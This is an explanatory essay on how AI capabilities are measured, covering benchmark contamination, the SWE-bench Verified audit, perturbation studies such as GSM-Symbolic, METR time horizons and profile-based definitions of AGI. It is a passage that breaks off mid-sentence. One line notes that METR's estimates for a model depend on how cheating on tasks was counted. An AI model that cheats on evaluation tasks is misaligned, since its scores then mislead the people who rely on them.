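In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) rewrote GSM8k, a public set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. If a model did worse on the new version, GSM1k, its GSM8k score was probably inflated.

This comparison works only if the two versions are equally hard. The researchers showed each writer three GSM8k problems and asked for new ones that took a given number of steps, written without using a language model. They discarded a problem if a second person reached a different answer, then matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes,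 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8k problems, so the new ones were, if anything, slightly easier.

The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both. With 1,205 problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so chance could easily explain a gap of one or two points but not a gap of 8.

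Even models with inflated scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models may have shown no gap because their developers were more careful, or because the models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. They think the second explanation is more likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination. The formula above also supports this explanation. Memorising the problems can barely raise the score of a model that can already solve 95% of them, so a small gap isn't evidence of clean training data.

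Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But one of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text a relatively low probability, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training conveyed the correct reasoning steps but not the questions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but hardly any gap. A score can therefore be inflated even if the model hasn't memorised the test, and exposure to a few test problems doesn't always inflate it.

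These results are now out of date. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so testers can't assume that its problems are new to today's models.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The model gets a problem description and the project's code from before the repair. It has to change the code to pass automatic tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released this set in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks to remove faulty ones.

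In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, starting with faulty tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular implementation, such as a function with a name that the description never mentions;
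- 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out;
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model often failed them. Still, the audit found faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If those tasks can't be solved without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

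The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, to test whether they could supply details it hadn't given them. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's ID number.

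The faulty tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. If a test requires a function name that the task description omits, a model that remembers the original repair can supply the name, while a model that writes equally good code without having seen it fails. Success on the tasks that seem hardest may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added, so its audit can't be used to correct old scores. The audit also doesn't show that the models are poor programmers. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of memorization. When OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, it reported that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better programming, practice on similar tasks and contamination could all have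 contributed. Results on tasks from private code would help to separate these causes.

### Private and renewed test sets

A fully private set never leaves the tester's control, so the tester has to run the model on machines that the developer can't monitor. That is difficult with commercial models, which usually run on the developer's own servers. A semi-private set, like the one for ARC-AGI-3, stays unpublished but passes through those servers. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to companies this way. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on it, but kept back some finished problems in case the rest leaked.

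Comparisons between public and private questions don't always reveal a problem. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimates the ability of 47 model configurations separately from its public and private questions. The two sets of estimates have a correlation of about 0.97, and no configuration does much better on the public questions. This is good evidence that contamination doesn't differ greatly between the models, but weaker evidence against contamination they all share. Such methods usually estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model has memorised looks easy. If the public questions were new when the paper came out in May 2026, the models had also had little opportunity to learn them.

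Renewed test sets replace old questions with new ones. Some testers use templates and change the numbers each time, so no model is given the same problem twice. Zhang and colleagues object that templates cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. Other testers collect tasks that people wrote after a model's training ended, but a lower score on them may just mean they are harder.

An older model can help show how much of a new model's lower score on new tasks is due to contamination and how much is due to harder tasks. Suppose that a new model scores 70% on tasks from 2025, which may be in its training data, and 58% on tasks from 2026, which can't be. A model from 2024, whose training data can't include either set, scores 50% and 45%. The older model's 5-point drop suggests that the 2026 tasks are harder, so only about 7 points of the new model's 12-point drop are evidence of contamination.

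Developers can prepare for a benchmark's format even when its questions are secret. Once the benchmark has published a few sample tasks, a developer can generate thousands of similar ones. A model trained on these will already be familiar with the type of question, even though the hidden questions themselves are new to it.

Repeated submissions also leak information about the answers. If the tester reports exact scores, a developer can change one answer and see whether the score goes up. Even without this, choosing the best of many submissions inflates the result. With 400 hidden questions and a true success rate of 80%, each score has a standard error of 2 points. The best of 20 equally good versions would score nearly 84% on average if their errors were independent. Testers can limit the number of submissions, round the scores, and keep a further set of questions for one final test.

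Outsiders can't check a private benchmark for mistakes. Anyone who reads the tasks in SWE-bench Verified can see its faults, but outsiders couldn't see them in a private benchmark with the same share of faulty tasks. Testers can let independent auditors see the questions, or publish each set when they retire it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions trusted third parties as one way to test on private data, but argues for releasing benchmarks in a form that people can use for testing and models can't learn from.

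### How new a task has to be

Held-out tasks differ in how much they can show about a model. For the chemistry model from the start, which scored 85% on written school questions, there are three possibilities:

- **New items of a known kind.** The model answers 400 fresh questions like the old ones. A good result rules out memorised answers, but not heavy practice on that type of question.
- **A new kind of task in a known domain.** The model has to plan an experiment or find the mistake in a laboratory report. A good result suggests that it can use its chemistry outside the format of the exam.
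- **A new domain.** The model drafts a contract or schedules deliveries. Only results like these bear directly on a general level.

"New" here means new to the model, which is hardest to establish for domains. A tester may never have asked the model about contracts, but the model was almost certainly trained on many thousands of them.

Familiarity alone doesn't invalidate a model's score, just as practising on past papers doesn't invalidate a medical student's exam result. OpenAI's comparison was with students who get the questions and answers before the test, which no examiner would accept, but practice on similar questions is different. If the claim is only that a model can solve school chemistry problems, such practice is a normal way to learn, and a good score on new problems supports the claim.

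The comparison with students is weaker when the claim is about a general level, because a model that passes an exam may lack everyday abilities that nearly all students have. Students also have to learn principles, because they can't memorise every possible case. A model can practise on far more questions than a student could read in a lifetime, and may reach the same score while understanding less about cases those questions don't cover.

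Practice is a bigger problem for claims about learning. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the abilities a general system needs, and a score on tasks a model has practised heavily is weak evidence that it can learn new ones. To compare models, testers can first give them all the same practice questions.

### Forecasting success and failure

The strictest test of a general capability level is to estimate a system's abilities from some tasks, forecast its results on others, and check the forecasts.

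Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

The researchers first rated what each question demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. A story about someone's false belief might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Another scale measures how long a competent person would need, because a question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, even though it needs no better arithmetic. The last measures how unusual the question is, which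 is meant to show when a model may have succeeded through familiarity. The researchers also rated, from 0 to 100, how hard each answer is to guess.

GPT-4o did all the rating because people would have taken too long. Five people also rated a sample and discussed their differences. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

As in item response theory, a model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, the researchers used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being measured. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would push that percentage below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. A model with an ability of 2 on some scale will probably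 fail a question that demands 4, and its profile of 18 abilities shows the likely reason.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly. Each program learned from the ratings of other questions and whether the model had answered them correctly. The researchers compared this method with two programs that worked from the text of the questions. One was a language model with extra training for this purpose, and the other used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers.

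The statistic AUROC measures how well each program told the model's successes from its failures. It is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1.

| New to the forecasting program | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
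|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The trained language model did as well as the demand ratings on new questions of a familiar kind. The ratings had a clear advantage only on new benchmarks, where the program with word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. Most of this difference would not have shown up if the three programs had been tested only on familiar kinds of question.

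Forecasts also need to be calibrated, so that a model succeeds on about 70% of the questions to which the program gives a 70% chance. The average calibration error for the demand ratings was 1 percentage point on new questions and 4 on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the trained language model on new benchmarks. But calibrated forecasts don't necessarily show which questions a model is more likely to answer correctly. GPT-4o answered 71% of all the questions correctly, so a forecast of 71% for every question would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a user decide which ones to give it.

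In *ADeLe*, Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the method, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on new tasks. The 2025 version of the paper gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these models on new questions, so the 88% may be an AUROC rather than the share of correct predictions. On entirely new tasks, the AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.84.

The study is strong evidence that the demand ratings contain information that carries over to new tasks. It is weaker evidence for the ability profiles, because the main forecasts came from programs trained directly on the ratings, without using the profiles. On new benchmarks, the forecasts were worst for o1, the most accurate model in the study, which is where a claim about a general level would need them most. AUROC was 0.71 for o1, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to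 a shortage of very hard questions, on which o1 would have failed more often. All the questions were text, only about 300 were useful for measuring the understanding of other minds, and the models are now old.

### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) extended the approach toward workplace tasks in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They had two language models rate how much each of nearly 20,000 benchmark questions demanded each of 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities on which the models' ratings disagreed, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded one ability often demanded others. They then estimated ability profiles for six AI systems from Google and OpenAI.

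In a survey of what jobs require, 410 employees each chose the five most important activities in their work. For each activity, they imagined a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by these points.

All six systems had similar profiles, with knowledge, language and social understanding among their strongest abilities and reasoning about objects among their weakest. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable for all 18 activities. This is weak evidence of how Google and OpenAI compare as developers, because the three OpenAI systems were small models.

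To check part of their method, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 systems with known abilities and estimated those abilities from the simulated answers. The correlation between true and estimated values ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across the eight abilities. But the simulation used the same formula as the estimation, so this shows only that the method works if the formula is right.

The simulation also exposed a difficulty in assigning a general level. The formula predicts the chance of success from a system's abilities and a constant, and raising every ability while lowering the constant by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. When each artificial system had its own constant, the method recovered relative strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92) but hardly recovered the overall level (0.12). When all the systems shared one constant, the correlation for the overall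 level rose to 0.98. Researchers can therefore infer a system's relative strengths from its answers alone, but to estimate its overall level they also have to make an assumption about the constant for all the systems.

The second check compared employees from partner companies with people recruited online. The two groups gave similar weights to the abilities behind each activity, with an average correlation of 0.80, so the weights don't depend much on who answered. Both groups could still be wrong in the same way, because people may not notice how much they rely on an ability such as keeping track of objects. An AI system may also do the same job in a different way.

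Prunty and colleagues did not test whether the systems do better at activities for which they have higher suitability scores. They describe the scores as comparative because employees rated how important an ability is, not how much of it the work demands. A score can suggest which system to try first, but not whether any of them would do the job well. The researchers could check the comparison by giving all six systems a sample of tasks from the employees' work and seeing whether higher scores go with better results.

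## Results under changed wording, changed tasks and repetition

A tester with no new tasks left can still learn a lot by changing an old one or repeating it. If the chemistry model correctly answers a question about burning hydrogen, for example, the tester can reword the question, change a quantity that affects the answer, or repeat the question exactly.

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
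| Original | How many grams of water form when 4 grams of hydrogen burn in plenty of oxygen? | 36 |
| Irrelevant change | On Tuesday Maria burns 4 grams of hydrogen in plenty of oxygen. How many grams of water does she get? | 36 |
| Relevant change | How many grams of water form when 4 grams of hydrogen burn in a sealed vessel with 16 grams of oxygen? | 18 |
| Repetition | The original question, eight times | 36 each time |

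Hydrogen combines with eight times its mass of oxygen, so 4 grams need 32 grams and make 36 grams of water. With only 16 grams of oxygen, half the hydrogen is left over.

A program that always printed "36" would pass every check except the one with the relevant change. Stable answers are therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the tester also checks that the answer changes when it should. A model that correctly answers 18 but fails when the question mentions Maria may know the chemistry and still be unreliable.

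Researchers call such changes perturbations. *perturber* (2026) describes a software service that produces them by rewording a question, simplifying it, adding typing errors, reordering its information, or translating it into another language and back. Even extra spaces changed a model's answer to some science questions.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known study of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models.

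They also made harder versions by adding clauses. In one problem, the price per minute of a phone call drops after ten minutes. A harder version adds a second drop after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills.

Another set, called No-Op, adds a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

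| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

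In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that chance could explain much of this. Phi-3.5-mini's scores, for example, differed by about 15 points between its best and worst sets. If the model has an 82% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, we should expect a range of about 17 points across 50 sets of 100 questions.

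The dispute about the drops depends on whether to treat the score on the original questions as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated Phi-3.5-mini's 88% as a fixed number and compared it with the average of the 50 new sets, which has a standard error of about half a point. By that comparison, the drop of 5.9 points is far too large to be due to chance. But if the 100 original questions are a sample of the questions someone could have asked, the 88% has its own standard error of 3.2 points. The drop is then about 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

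Ivanova and colleagues used a test that allows for both errors and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Two of these four results may come from mistakes in the published table. The table gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned variant the same score on the new versions, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Two variants of Llama 3 8B also share a score.

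Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that answers shouldn't behave like tosses of a weighted coin, because someone who understands a problem and has solved it should almost always solve it again when a name is changed. They accepted that their results were not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their standard is reasonable when only names change, but changing the numbers can make the arithmetic harder.

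In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the models and compared each question with its own variants. They found a significant change for eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original questions, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

They then changed the worked examples shown to these eight models before each question. For five models, the effect was no longer significant with any of the four alternative formats. Another model, Phi-2, still did worse on the new versions when it answered in words, but not when it wrote a short program to do the calculation. That points to weak arithmetic rather than a failure to understand the problem.

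Non-significant results don't prove that the drops were zero, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of several points can easily go undetected. The critics also agreed that the irrelevant details had a large effect, because every model did significantly worse when questions included them.

### Have the drops become smaller?

Most changes of wording and format have little effect on the strongest models of 2026, but some other changes still cause large drops in their scores. As recently as October 2025, *MathRobust-LV* reported that all the models it tested on GSM-Symbolic lost accuracy.

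*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the irrelevant-detail test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original No-Op questions were never public, so Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 questions. The drops at first resembled those of 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the details were irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that a later review had counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. It approved only 117 questions. On those 117, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

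GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its drop disappeared too, so the cleaner questions explain the change better than progress between models does. But using one language model to check the questions may have removed those that mislead language models in general. When a second model checked them, it approved 36% of the details instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Human reviewers would be a more independent check. Even so, ambiguity doesn't explain some of the original mistakes. For example, when asked what a customer should pay now, o1-preview used last year's lower prices.

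*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also lost a lot of accuracy, and some scored zero when the text was distorted or encoded in an unusual way. Clearly irrelevant details in school arithmetic had hardly affected Opus 4.6, so robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another.

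*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic and applied seven kinds of change at increasing strength. The stronger models still performed largely well with new wording and formats, but their performance fell sharply on questions with impossible premises, such as picking 44 kiwis from a tree that has only 30. The right response is to say that the question has no answer. A model that answers anyway has missed a relevant change, which matters more to a claim of expertise than an error caused by extra spaces.

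### How wording adds uncertainty

A benchmark usually asks each question in only one way. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a score from such a test can't be interpreted until the tester says what "capability" means and what else could affect the result. In the simplest model they consider, the result on question *i* is:

*φᵢ* = *θᵢ* + *s*(*xᵢ*) + *εᵢ*

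Here *φᵢ* is the observed result, *θᵢ* is the model's underlying success rate on that question, *s*(*xᵢ*) is the shift caused by the wording *xᵢ*, and *εᵢ* is random error. They assume that the shifts average zero over all the natural ways to ask the question.

Repeating a question in the same words reduces the random error but not the shift in score caused by the wording. Adding more questions may not remove this shift either, because the same people usually write the whole benchmark in a similar style. If that style suits a model, its score will be too high however many questions there are.

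Suppose a model scores 70% on 250 questions. The usual standard error is 2.9 points. If the question writers' style typically moves a score by 4 points in either direction, the combined standard error is √(2.9² + 4²) = 4.9 points, and the 95% margin grows from about 6 points to about 10. With 20 independent wordings of every question, the 4 points would shrink to 4 ÷ √20, or 0.9.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, including finding rhymes, recognising sarcasm and recommending films. They used 20 rewordings of each question and also shuffled the answer options where relevant. Scores on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 points. The direction of the difference depended on the model. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than its average over the rewordings, while a Qwen model scored higher.

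Results on individual questions were much less stable, typically falling 10 to 50 points from their average. Wording also affected which model came first. On questions about causes, two smaller models beat larger ones from the same families with the original wording but lost to them on average across the rewordings.

When Jo and Wilson averaged over the rewordings, the error bars became narrower, because 20 versions of a question give a steadier estimate than one. A score from a single wording is more uncertain than its ordinary error bar indicates.

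The shifts were generally smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, at up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on difficult science questions. Jo and Wilson call this a first probe because it covered only two tasks. No tester can list all the natural ways to ask a question, so an average over 20 wordings also depends on how the tester chose them.

### Eight successes in a row

If a model has a 90% chance of completing a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is:

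0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The same calculation applies to a job with eight steps, if each step must succeed and the model can't correct its mistakes. The model would need a 98.7% success rate on each step to have a 90% chance of completing all eight.

Evaluators use "pass^k" for the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, and "pass@k" for the chance that at least one does. The two results can be very different. An average success rate isn't enough to calculate either one for a whole benchmark, as these three imaginary models show.

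| Success rates | Average | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | almost 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine-tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model that always fails the same tenth of the tasks may be the most useful of the three, if its user can identify those tasks and give them to someone else. The first model could fail any task at any time, so someone has to check all its work. Testers can tell such models apart only if they repeat each task and publish the results task by task.

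A tester also learns little from repeating a question if the model always picks the most probable next word, which is how Mirzadeh and colleagues ran most of their models. Such a model should give the same answer every time, right or wrong, so the tester has to change the question to find out how fragile the answer is. A tester who wants to know what users will experience should repeat the task with the users' settings.

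### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

The time horizon METR estimates for a model depends on the success rate it requires. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR can use the task length at which its fitted curve crosses 80% success instead of 50%.

In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. A claim that the model does two days' work would therefore depend on using only the 50% figure. At 80%, the horizon is less than half a working day, and the model would still fail a fifth of the tasks of that length.

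METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how large the gap between the two horizons is. The 80% horizon is well within the range METR can measure.

METR doesn't appear to have published a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra. Its June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depend too heavily on how it counted cheating to give a firmer figure for newer models.

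The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* reported older METR results for GPT-5, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. METR's curve is logistic, so the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. Extending the curve through those two points gives estimated horizons of about 9 minutes at 90% success and about half a minute at 99%.

The last figure is an extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally. At high success rates, a few odd failures can greatly affect the curve. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* observed that Grok 4 had failed tasks that take people two seconds and two minutes, which may have lowered its 80% horizon. A faulty task or a formatting error may cause such failures, so testers should look at them before concluding that the model is unreliable at everything.

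Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which would take its 50% horizon to about three and a half hours. The same change lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The statistical uncertainty is also large. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

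The required success rate depends on what the level means. A rate of 50% may be good enough if a programmer can check a result in a minute and ask again, but even 80% is far too low if "expert" means someone whose work a client can use without checking it. The level's definition therefore has to include a success rate, preferably one that testers have measured in human experts.

People can also fail the 16-hour tasks that define a 16-hour horizon. The review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that some of METR's human testers gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time. METR calculated each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful testers' times only. If one tester succeeds in 2 hours, another in 4.5 hours and a third fails, the task counts as a 3-hour task (√(2 × 4.5)). A model that succeeds half the time on such tasks may be closer to human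 performance than "50%" suggests.

### Comparing people and models on altered tasks

People also make mistakes when a task changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the results of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would vary less than the models' did. Ivanova and colleagues replied that people make mistakes when copying or adding numbers. Neither group tested people on the altered questions, so this part of their disagreement is unresolved.

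To find out whether changes to questions affect models more than people, researchers could give both the same originals and variants, with comparable time and aids. Each person should see only one version of a question, because solving the first would help with the second. Suppose that people's scores fall by 6 points, from 92% to 86%, and a model's by 15, from 95% to 80%. The extra 9 points of the model's drop need an explanation that doesn't apply to people. If both fell by 15 points, the drop would not be a reason to rank the model below those people.

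Some changes make a task harder for any solver. If a model gets each step of a calculation right 97% of the time, it will solve a four-step problem 89% of the time and a six-step problem 83% of the time, even if it understands both equally well. A lower score after a tester adds clauses to a problem could therefore result from occasional slips, even if the model's reasoning is sound. To control for this, testers can keep the number of steps and the size of the numbers the same, or give the model a calculator.

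*GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new versions of a problem while keeping its final answer fixed, so testers do not have to work out the answers again. But a model that has memorised the answer could still produce it, so these variants are less useful for detecting memorisation than variants with new answers.

A model may also fail a test because of something incidental to the ability being tested. When Długosz and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to use an unfamiliar answer format, it often returned nothing. They suggest that the model couldn't follow the format and solve the problem at the same time. Bean and colleagues recommend a separate format test, which would help to check this.

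The same failure can also point to different missing skills. Jo and Wilson first assumed that recommending films requires social reasoning, so poor results lowered the models' scores for that skill. When they added a lack of world knowledge as another possible cause, their estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, although the models' answers were the same. A quiz about the films would help decide between the two explanations.

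Before attributing a lower score to the model, testers should also check that a supposedly harmless change has not made the question faulty. One of Jo and Wilson's sample questions asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The reworded version offers "bear" and "wear", which both rhyme with it. This may only be a misprint, but a model answering such a question could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

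When a tester changes the meaning of a test item, a useful control is an edit that changes about as much text but keeps the meaning. Without it, the tester can't tell whether a model reacted to the new meaning or just to different words. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) used such controls to study models' internal activity. Changes of meaning had more effect than the matched superficial edits, but rewordings that kept the meaning also had strong effects, sometimes even stronger. The researchers concluded that these comparisons didn't isolate meaning.

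Whether a demand is incidental depends on the claim. Typing errors have nothing to do with chemistry, so a tester who wants to measure chemical knowledge should remove them. But someone who claims that a model is an expert office worker can't dismiss its failures on messy emails, because reading messy emails is part of the job.

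## Turning a profile of results into a level

Testing a system on many tasks, including new and altered ones, produces a capability profile, a set of results with one for each ability. To turn the profile into a level, someone has to decide how much each ability counts, whether strengths can make up for weaknesses, which people to compare the system with, and where to put the cut-off. Two people who accept every result can still assign different levels if they make these decisions differently.

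### Ten abilities worth 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as good as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of factor analysis. The map has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrower ones below those. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and weighted them equally because they wanted the score to reward breadth.

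| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability consists of narrower ones with their own points. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A model earns one science point for proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and both points for proficiency in two or more, so a model that knows no biology can get full marks for science. It can show proficiency with the top mark in an Advanced Placement exam, which American school students take, as long as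 it also passes checks for memorisation and robustness.

The common-sense points require more than 85% on a benchmark of everyday physical questions and more than 80% on one about moral judgements. There is no partial credit, so a model that scores 84% and 95% gets none of these points. The total therefore depends on many small cut-offs, even before anyone chooses the total that counts as AGI.

"A Definition of AGI" describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and people grade a system themselves with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but different graders can reach different totals. If one grader gives a model 57% and another gives its successor 61%, the difference may come from the graders rather than the models.

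GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of adults. The results tables don't include human scores, so a reader can't tell what a typical well-educated adult would score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested. Many graduates would probably fall short, so requiring 100% for AGI sets a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests.

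GPT-5 scores zero on retaining new information, such as the name of someone the user introduced the day before. Developers partly work around this by letting a model read very long documents, or its own earlier conversations, each time it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they can make a system look more general than it is. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

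### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and much less on the tenth. The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so one very low score reduces it much more than it reduces the arithmetic mean. The minimum is the tenth score.

| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
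|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93.3% | 50% |

With a cut-off of 80%, all four systems pass on their arithmetic mean, only the last passes on its geometric mean, and none passes on its minimum score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets a system look general while lacking an essential ability. His alternative starts from the generalised mean of the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

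*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores severely. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. Fourati doesn't choose one exponent. He averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which amounts to finding the area under the curve and dividing by its width:

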